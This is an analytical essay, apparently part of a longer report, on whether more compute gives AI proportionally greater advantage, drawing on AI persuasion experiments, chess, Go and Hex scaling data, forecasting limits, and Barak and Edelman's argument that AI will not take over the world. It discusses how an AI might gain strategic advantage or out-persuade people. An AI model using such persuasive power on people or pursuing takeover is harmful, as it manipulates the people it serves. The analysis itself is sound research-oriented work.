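That ceiling applied only to written messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models for up to ten turns about one of 707 policy positions, rating their agreement before and after. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. Across 17 base models spanning more than four orders of magnitude in training compute, each tenfold increase added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The leading models of the time had a total effect of about 10.6 points, so ten times the compute would make one about 15 per cent more persuasive. If the same trend held for a millionfold increase, which nobody has tested, the effect would not quite double.

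Among the leading models, more training compute did not always mean more persuasion. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 took about 12 times as much compute to train as GPT-4o, but it moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. In a direct comparison, an earlier GPT-4o of the same size was 3.5 points less persuasive than the later one. The difference came from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised a small model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o. They did this by using another model to choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies.

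Newer models can persuade people better than professional campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that in August 2025, conversations with chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The results also depended on details unrelated to compute. Telling the models to rely on facts made Claude slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 much less persuasive.

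*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of raw speed. The researchers recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. After this coaching, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, and the AI moved it by 4.1 points more. Before the coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second, more than 500 times the rate. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

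The AI's advantage came from speed and volume, but writing 500 times faster made it only about 1.4 times as persuasive. The person on the other side still had to read at human speed. Even so, this 1.4-fold advantage was enough to win consistently. None of the 275 people who competed had an estimated effect above the AI's, and in a separate experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations.

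### The complexity argument

Some writers have concluded from diminishing returns that runaway growth in AI's intelligence is impossible. In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten made a careful version of this argument on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that a machine cleverer than people would design even better machines, leading "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion. Felten noted that chess computers' Elo ratings had risen linearly while their hardware improved exponentially. If designing machines is like that, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after time *T* it has reached roughly *T* log *T*. At *T* = 100 that is about 460, whereas growth proportional to intelligence itself would have reached about 10^43. Felten didn't claim to know that machine design works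 this way, but he found it "very plausible" from his knowledge of complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

A bolder version of the argument relies on problems that get exponentially harder as they grow. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps, a million times the compute lets you handle only 20 more parts. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument as saying that most tasks that matter are of this kind, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and therefore earns only slightly greater rewards and has only a slightly greater effect on the world.

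Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is very hard in this sense, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. Complexity theory also ignores, by design, differences in hardware and programming that can make one system orders of magnitude faster than another. A small advantage can also matter a great deal over repeated games, since a player who wins 94 per cent of single games wins about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

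Gwern's most striking example compares animals by neuron count. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Returns to extra neurons seem to diminish throughout this series, yet humans took over the planet, so diminishing returns don't imply that AI will be weak. But the compute ratio is still a poor proxy for strategic advantage. Elephants have 267 billion neurons and, like the big-brained whales that Bostrom mentioned, have no power over people. Gwern suggests that elephants' huge bodies use up many of those neurons.

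A theorem from October 2026 gives some support to both sides. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and for decades computer scientists assumed that nobody could get the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, disproved this by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

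The new exponent of 1.9992 hardly changes how much a given computer can do. For a billion numbers, the new method takes (10^9)^(−0.0008), or about 98.4 per cent, of the old number of steps, and constant factors, which this figure ignores, could easily wipe out the saving. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the saving reached half, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A computer a million times more powerful could handle a list 1,000 times longer with the old method and 1,003 times longer with the new one. Gwern had warned that some supposed barriers rest on unproved conjectures that might turn out to be false, as the 3SUM conjecture did.

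### Diminishing in what unit?

Whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure performance. Felten's readers raised this objection at once. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he granted that any measure that grows linearly can be turned into one that grows exponentially by exponentiating it. He defended Elo as the natural scale for chess because chess officials had chosen it to classify human players. But that convention doesn't show how much better one player is than another in any sense that matters outside chess.

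The objection is strong for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 0.7 per cent of its attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step it completes 61 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it completes 95 per cent. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore takes the model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that ten times more compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. For a model scoring 90 per cent, however, two points would remove a fifth of its errors.

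Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, now accept that its conclusion depends on how performance is measured. If each step fails with a small probability *ε*, the longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps, so dividing the error rate by ten makes the feasible task ten times longer. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every bounded measure is meek, including any test scored out of 100. An unbounded measure with well-behaved growth is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In the race described earlier, the lead in loss fell from 0.20 to 0.09, but the small developer's excess loss went from about twice the big developer's to about seven times, so the lead kept growing when measured as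 a ratio of excess losses.

Task length is the best-known measure of AI capability. Chen and colleagues quote METR's finding that the length of task that leading AI agents can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at almost five hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, more than doubled that. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* remarks that this was a bigger advance, in hours, than all earlier progress combined.

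This growth is exponential, but compute has grown exponentially too. Doubling every seven months means that task length grows 3.3-fold a year. If the effective compute of leading models grew 14-fold a year, as *Meek Models* assumes, then each tenfold increase in effective compute made feasible tasks about 2.8 times longer. That is a much larger gain than the loss figures suggest, but it is less than proportional. Task length would have to double about every three months to keep up with effective compute. The jump to Opus 4.6 suggests that it may sometimes grow that fast, but a single jump is weak evidence, and METR's measure is very sensitive at the top, where passing a few more test tasks multiplies the estimated length.

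*No good y-axis* argues that we have no measure of how much more capable one model is than another. Scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test when your friend scores 4 suggests that you are better at maths, but not that you are 50 per cent better. If that is right, critics of the argument from processing power can't show in general that returns diminish. This is a bigger problem for the argument's defenders, because the Performance premise needs a unit in which plans become 10,000 times better, and they haven't named one.

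The obvious measure of performance in a conflict is the chance of winning, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Against an opponent who doesn't improve, extra compute may matter enormously around the point where the AI begins to win, but it adds almost nothing beyond that. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, and a data centre could hardly do so more often.

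## Chess and Go engines: rating, compute and the ceiling

Testers can directly measure how much extra thinking time helps a board game program by playing it against a copy of itself that has more time. They report the results as Elo ratings, the scale Felten used in his argument about diminishing returns. Results for the strongest chess engines support his argument, but weaker players often improve at least in proportion to the extra compute.

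### Elo and proportional returns

The Elo system gives every player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their average score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player with a 400-point rating lead should be ten times as likely to win as the opponent, an expected score of about 91 per cent. A 70-point lead gives about 60 per cent, and a 14-point lead about 52 per cent.

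If returns were proportional, doubling a player's compute would double its odds, *E*/(1 − *E*). By the formula, that would add 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, to its rating. More generally, if each doubling adds *g* points, the odds grow as compute to the power *g*/120. At 60 points per doubling, they grow with the square root of compute. People can measure the exponent in the Performance step, at least for chess.

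### What a doubling buys

In October 2021, the computer chess site rebel13.nl tested Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, then the two strongest engines, by playing each against a copy of itself. One copy averaged a second per move and the other had more time.

| Time advantage | Stockfish 14's score | Dragon 2.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 times | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| 8 times | 62.5% | 70.7% |
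| 16 times | 66.8% | 74.4% |

Sixteen times the thinking time gave Stockfish odds of 2 to 1, an exponent of 0.25. The same increase gave Dragon odds of nearly 3 to 1, an exponent of 0.38. At Stockfish's rate, 10,000 times the thinking time would give odds of only 10 to 1. This is probably an overestimate, because later doublings tend to add less than earlier ones. The site also pitted other engines against copies of themselves with twice the time, and these are some of the gains in Elo points.

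| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Fruit's returns were almost exactly proportional all the way. Stockfish 14's were less than a third of that from the start. (Its rise from 15 to 24 is probably noise.)

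Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) follows a single engine over a much wider range. He started with Stockfish 8 examining 17.5 million positions per move, played it against a copy with half the time, and repeated this until he had halved the time twelve times and the engine examined only 4,300 positions per move. Its rating fell from 3,302 to 1,903.

| Positions per move | Total gain in Elo | Gain per doubling | Exponent |
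|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 225 | 1.9 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 101 | 0.8 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 24 | 0.2 |

Single doublings are noisier than these groups. The last one added only 14 points, but that figure comes from 100 games and could easily be off by 30. An older series for another engine, Houdini 3, also shows diminishing returns, though the decline is more gradual. Its first doubling, from 2,000 positions to 4,000, added 303 points, and its last, from 2 million to 4 million, added 79. Going from 1 million to 2 million positions still added 93 points for Houdini, compared with 35 for Stockfish 8. So where returns fall off depends on the engine as well as on chess. Hippke suggested in the comments on his post that one reason is that developers tune their engines for the speeds at which they test and compete.

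Better software can also outweigh an enormous difference in hardware. Hippke puts Kasparov's 1997 rating at 2,860, a level that Stockfish 8 reached by examining roughly 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, which narrowly beat Kasparov that year, examined about 200 million positions a second, so in a three-minute move it examined several hundred thousand times as many as Stockfish 8 needed. The comparison is rough because ratings for people and engines come from separate pools of players, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, which came out eight years later.

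Chess is one task where parallel hardware is nearly as good as faster hardware. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the developers' test results, running the engine on eight processor threads instead of one gained 179 rating points in an older test, while giving one thread eight times as long gained 218.

### Why the curve flattens

A chess engine looks ahead by trying its own moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each additional half-move, called a ply, multiplies the number of positions, so depth grows only with the logarithm of compute. Good engines slow this multiplication by discarding most moves early. The Stockfish developers report that at a depth of 50 plies, version 15.1 searched on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each ply. At that rate, doubling the compute adds about 1.7 plies.

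Extra plies also add less rating as the search gets deeper. In Stockfish's tests, searching nine plies deep instead of eight was worth 186 points, and searching eighteen instead of seventeen was worth 52. As play improves, looking further changes the move in fewer positions, and a better move changes the result in fewer games.

The limit is perfect play, which never throws away a won or drawn position. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and draws do become more common as players get stronger. In the databases used by rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, draws made up about 32 per cent of all human games, 52 per cent of games in the collection for ratings of 2,500 and above, and 89 per cent of games in a series of engine championship finals. The figure is higher still for today's engines. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a statistical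 model, fitted by Stockfish's developers to two million recent games, that gives a 98.7 per cent chance of a draw when the engine scores a middlegame position as level. In correspondence chess, where players use engines and take days over each move, a contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* said that the only decisive games in one world championship final came about because a competitor died.

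### A limit on skill or on the scale?

Frequent draws make Elo a poor measure of skill among the strongest players. If two players draw 98 games in a hundred and the better one wins the other two, it scores 51 per cent, which gives it a lead of only 7 Elo points. Even a perfect player could not be rated much higher than an opponent that nearly always draws with it.

Testers get round this by starting from openings that give one side a clear advantage and playing each opening twice with the colours reversed. The better engine should win with the good side and sometimes avoid losing with the bad one. On Stefan Pohl's rating list, which uses this method, one engine outscored its opponent in 61 per cent of 60,000 game pairs.

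The measured rating gap between two engines depends heavily on the choice of openings. In games with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones. A 72-point lead means a score of only 60 per cent, but Stockfish 17 won 13,475 of the 35,840 game pairs played from balanced openings and lost 131.

The developers prefer a measure based on the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with pairs won 2–0 counting double. A ratio of ten to one equals 100 points. Their data can be used to estimate how much of the flattening comes from the scale. The developers gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times as long as Stockfish 17, so Stockfish 14's improvement can be averaged over three doublings of its time.

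| Measure of Stockfish 14's gain per doubling | From 10 seconds per side | From 60 seconds per side |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 41 | 21 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 61 | 39 |
| Game-pair measure, balanced openings | 64 | 52 |
| Game-pair measure, unbalanced openings | 67 | 57 |

On the ordinary scale with balanced openings, a doubling is worth half as much when the games are already longer. On the game-pair measure, its value falls by less than a fifth. Most of the apparent drop in returns therefore comes from the effect of frequent draws on the ordinary scale, but returns still decline somewhat.

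This helps to reconcile conflicting claims about the newest engines. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost nothing for top engines. But when Stockfish's developers played each version from 5 to 17.1 against itself, with 20 per cent more time for one side, the extra time added around 30 points for nearly every version and 29 for the newest. Only about half of those games were draws. Blass is roughly right about long games from a level start, but more thinking still improves the moves.

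Engines are also still improving. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January, 395 points above Stockfish 11 in its shortest games and 225 points above it in its longest. Stockfish 19 has since gained as much as 44 points on version 18, winning over three game pairs for each one it loses.

Extra skill has no value to someone who cares only about the result if the game still ends in a draw. This applies only while the weaker side can start from a balanced position. Holding a draw from a worse position may require skill that the weaker side didn't previously have to show.

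### How far up the ceiling is

Most estimates of the rating for perfect play are extrapolated from engine matches played at increasing thinking times. In 2016, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Andreas Strangmüller repeatedly doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo 9.3 and played 3,000 games at each step. Members of the TalkChess forum fitted curves to the results in the thread *Doubling of time control*. One of them estimated that at about 3,700 to 3,800 on the scale of CCRL, a long-running engine rating list, every game would be a draw and further doublings would add no strength, though he called this a guess.

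By 2021, Stockfish 14 had reached 3,745 on CCRL's list for fast games, and Stockfish 17 later won over a hundred times as many game pairs against it as it lost. The 2016 estimate was therefore a fair guess at where one engine's returns from more compute would run out, but a poor guide to the limit of chess skill. Perfect play may not have a single rating, since ratings depend on the openings and the pool of opponents. A perfect player that accepted draws might score worse against weak opponents than an imperfect one that set traps.

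The ceiling is far above human players, so none of this helps them. In Hippke's series, returns dropped sharply after about a million positions per move, at which point Stockfish 8 was rated 3,205. That is 345 points above his figure for Kasparov, so Kasparov could expect about one point in every eight games. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

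The flattening therefore limits how much one superhuman engine can gain over another, but it does not help a person who already loses to one of them.

### Hex and Go

Hex is a useful comparison because it has no draws. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He played 2,800 snapshots of these networks against one another, with 1,024 games for each pair.

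Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. This means the odds of winning grew as compute to the power of 1.25, slightly faster than proportionally. Jones wrote that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He compared this to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Doubling your compute in that game gives you exactly a two-thirds chance, as if each player had a pool of strategies and the better pick won. Jones thought the similarity might be a coincidence.

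The gains continue until play is perfect and then stop. On the 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took one gaming graphics card just under three hours, and a rival with a million times more compute could only match that play.

The ceiling is further away on larger boards. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and added 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play. If that continued to a 19×19 board, which Jones did not test, perfect play would take nearly 300 million times as much compute as on 9×9. This is a point in favour of the argument from processing power, because war and politics are much bigger games than chess, and an AI might gain a lot from extra compute for a long time before it came near any limit. But the compute needed to do any better than random play also rose fourfold with each step, so a given amount of compute produced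 less progress towards perfect play on a larger board.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found scaling in Connect Four and Pentago similar to that in Hex. To check that their method of calculating Elo hadn't produced this pattern, they recalculated how ratings rose with network size using games against solvers instead of games between AlphaZero players, and got almost the same exponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that because Elo is a logarithmic scale, a rating that rises with the logarithm of compute is equivalent to playing strength that rises as a power of compute.

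AlphaZero-type engines can also trade training compute for search compute. In Jones's experiments, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times more compute during play. Go engines show the same trade-off on a larger scale. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues report that KataGo, the strongest public Go engine, becomes superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move. They built an engine on a different kind of neural network, using under 4 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it needed to search 32,768 positions per move to match the best humans.

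Go players can measure a gap in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Unlike winning percentages, this measure doesn't saturate. Before superhuman engines existed, professionals traditionally guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives a firmer upper limit, stating that a professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any human or AI. So although humans can't match perfect play in an even game, its advantage over a professional is worth fewer than nine stones.

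### A weak player that beats a superhuman engine

Elo assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. Wang and colleagues found an exception. They trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. The adversary played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its training took 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

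The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

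Searching more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against an adversary that searched 600 positions per move. KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games when it searched a million positions per move, and 72 per cent when it searched ten million, more than 16,000 times as many as the adversary. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

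A strong human player on the team then studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to the engine's training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each.

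| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining stopped the attacks KataGo had already faced, and it meant that new ones took more compute. The adversary that won 42 per cent of games used 26 per cent as much compute as the engine it attacked. Another, which used under 5 per cent as much, won 81 per cent of games when the retrained engine searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Still, none of the defences made the engine as robust as a person, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to avoid.

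So a high rating predicts a player's results against opponents like those it has already faced, but the prediction can be badly wrong for an opponent who has found a specific weakness. This is a reason to doubt that an AI with a huge lead in compute would beat every human opponent, but a weaker reason for people to feel safe. KataGo had been public for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many professionals and enthusiasts who used it had exploited the flaw. Finding it took another AI, unlimited practice against an exact copy, and an opponent that didn't learn between games.

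## Prediction and long-range planning

Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board and knows every legal reply, someone planning a merger or a war has to predict what each action will lead to with only partial information about a world that other people keep changing. Extra thinking improves such predictions, but how much it can improve them depends on how far ahead the planner is predicting.

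### How chaos limits foresight

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the atmosphere with an error *e*₀, and errors double every two days. After *t* days the error is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/2)

The forecast is worthless once the error reaches some size *D*, at which it does no better than quoting the average for the season. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

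*T* = 2 × log₂(*D*/*e*₀) days

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the initial state *k* times more precisely extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ *k* days. A thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40.

Extra compute improves forecasts even less than this suggests. Weather models divide the atmosphere into cells, and halving the width of the cells takes about eight times the compute, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps have to be half as long. If the error shrank in proportion to the width, making the error a thousand times smaller would take a billion times the compute. The forecaster would also need far more detailed measurements, and clever processing can only partly make up for missing ones.

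The formula also shows when a better forecaster has an advantage. Suppose one forecaster starts with an error of about 3 per cent of *D* and another with an error a thousand times smaller.

| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error (share of *D*) | Precise forecaster's error (share of *D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 3% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

At two days, both forecasts are good enough for most purposes. Between ten and twenty days, the precise forecast is still almost entirely accurate, while the ordinary one is no longer useful. At thirty days, both are useless.

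### Weather forecasts

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Meteorologists have long believed that day-to-day weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks, because errors grow fastest at small scales. Better measurements would then extend forecasts by less and less. If the first halving of the error added two days and each later halving added 20 per cent less than the one before, no number of halvings could add more than ten days in total.

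Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They searched for the starting conditions that would have given the AI weather model GraphCast its best forecasts of the weather in 2020. These conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the researchers already knew what weather had followed, and they leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in time for a real forecast. When they gave the same conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so part of the correction compensated for GraphCast's own errors. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which uses a small version of GraphCast, limits its results to large-scale weather because the model's grid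 is too coarse for anything smaller. The two-week limit is supposed to come from those smaller scales. The limit may be longer than meteorologists thought, but nobody has yet forecast past two weeks in practice.

AI has reduced the time and energy that forecasting takes more clearly than it has extended how far ahead we can forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an AI model alongside its physics-based one, and according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the AI model is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. That study found the physics-based forecasts substantially better at every range it examined, although statistical correction removed much of the gap. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which introduces a newer AI model, instead finds AI models generally well ahead of the Centre's physics-based forecasts. Results also vary with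 the kind of weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the Centre's AI model did better than the physics-based one on moderate rain but worse on rain above 10 millimetres. The thousandfold difference in energy use is therefore a very poor guide to which model forecasts better.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the same reasoning to strategy. They assume that AI will far outperform people in many fields, and they still doubt that it would out-plan them over the long run. Their argument has five steps:

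1. The further ahead people look, the less certain they can be about the consequences of an action.
2. Companies and countries involve so many unpredictable people that, beyond some horizon, nobody can do better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Superior information processing therefore helps most at middle horizons, where the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable.
4. Engineering, medicine and law mostly involve middle horizons, while leading a company or a country, or taking over the world, involves much longer ones.
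5. So AI will have a large advantage over people as an engineer and a much smaller one, if any, as a chief executive.

The third step matches the table of forecasters above and advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting skill. He tells forecasters to concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. But in the table, the precise forecaster's zone reaches 20 days further than the ordinary forecaster's, so a superior mind would find some questions worth thinking about that look hopeless to us, although its zone grows much more slowly than its processing power.

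Barak and Edelman illustrate the conclusion with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human in charge can understand the reason and check whether the plan works. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think such strategies work in chess because the game has no random events, and that in the real world an unforeseen event would usually wreck them.

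They also expect long-range planners to be hard to train. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A program can return to an earlier position in a game and try again, but it can't do this in the real world. Developers have since made more progress on this problem than the essay would suggest, as the growth in METR's task lengths shows. But those tasks are still measured in hours, far short of plans that span years.

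The fourth step is the weakest. One reader of the essay objected that scientists often pursue very long-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton developed an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. The reader added that many chief executives are mainly trying to do well next quarter. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough.

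### The Swedish scores

Barak and Edelman support the fourth and fifth steps with data that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues took from cognitive tests of Swedish men entering the army. The average score is 5. The third column gives the distance above that average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

| Occupation | Mean score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
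|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large companies score lower on cognitive tests than doctors, though they earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They grant that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that firms paying such high salaries would keep choosing the wrong people.

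This test is too strict. Doctors don't come from the top 0.1 per cent either, yet Barak and Edelman treat medicine as a field where cognitive skill helps. The scores also partly reflect how people enter each job, since medical schools select students largely by academic results, while voters and company boards do not. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, as one would expect if cognitive ability were more useful in bigger jobs, though it could also mean that large companies have more applicants to choose from.

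An even bigger problem is that all these scores come from people. A difference of about half a standard deviation between a mayor and a doctor can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do. Barak and Edelman have a partial answer. In computing, once a machine passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. They think humans crossed a similar threshold with language, and that total resources have mattered more than individual brilliance ever since. But being able to compute something eventually is little help to someone who needs the answer before an opponent acts. And if total resources matter most, compute has a larger role. The Swedish scores are therefore weak evidence about AI. The argument from chaos is stronger, because it applies to any mind, however clever.

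### AI against the best human forecasters

Researchers can test the second and third steps more directly by comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently predicted events better than their peers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligent AI is near and predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events contain so much unavoidable randomness that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

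The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that pit a team of AI systems against ten professional forecasters. Each side's forecast combines those of its members. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(a/p), where a and p are the probabilities that the AI team and the professionals gave to the true outcome. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the following average scores per question:

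| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of one per cent, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

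AI and human forecasters have also performed about equally in other contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, Cassi AI's, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts, collected in 2024. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a live contest, for the first time. Two months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had given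 an AI only a 15 per cent chance of winning that summer's Cup.

AI reached this level while working much faster than people. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That is about 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. Yet AI and human forecasters are about equally accurate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville thinks AI has worse judgement than people and makes up for it by checking nearly every part of a forecast against historical data. On this view, speed has been essential to AI's progress, but AI has used much of it to match people rather than surpass them.

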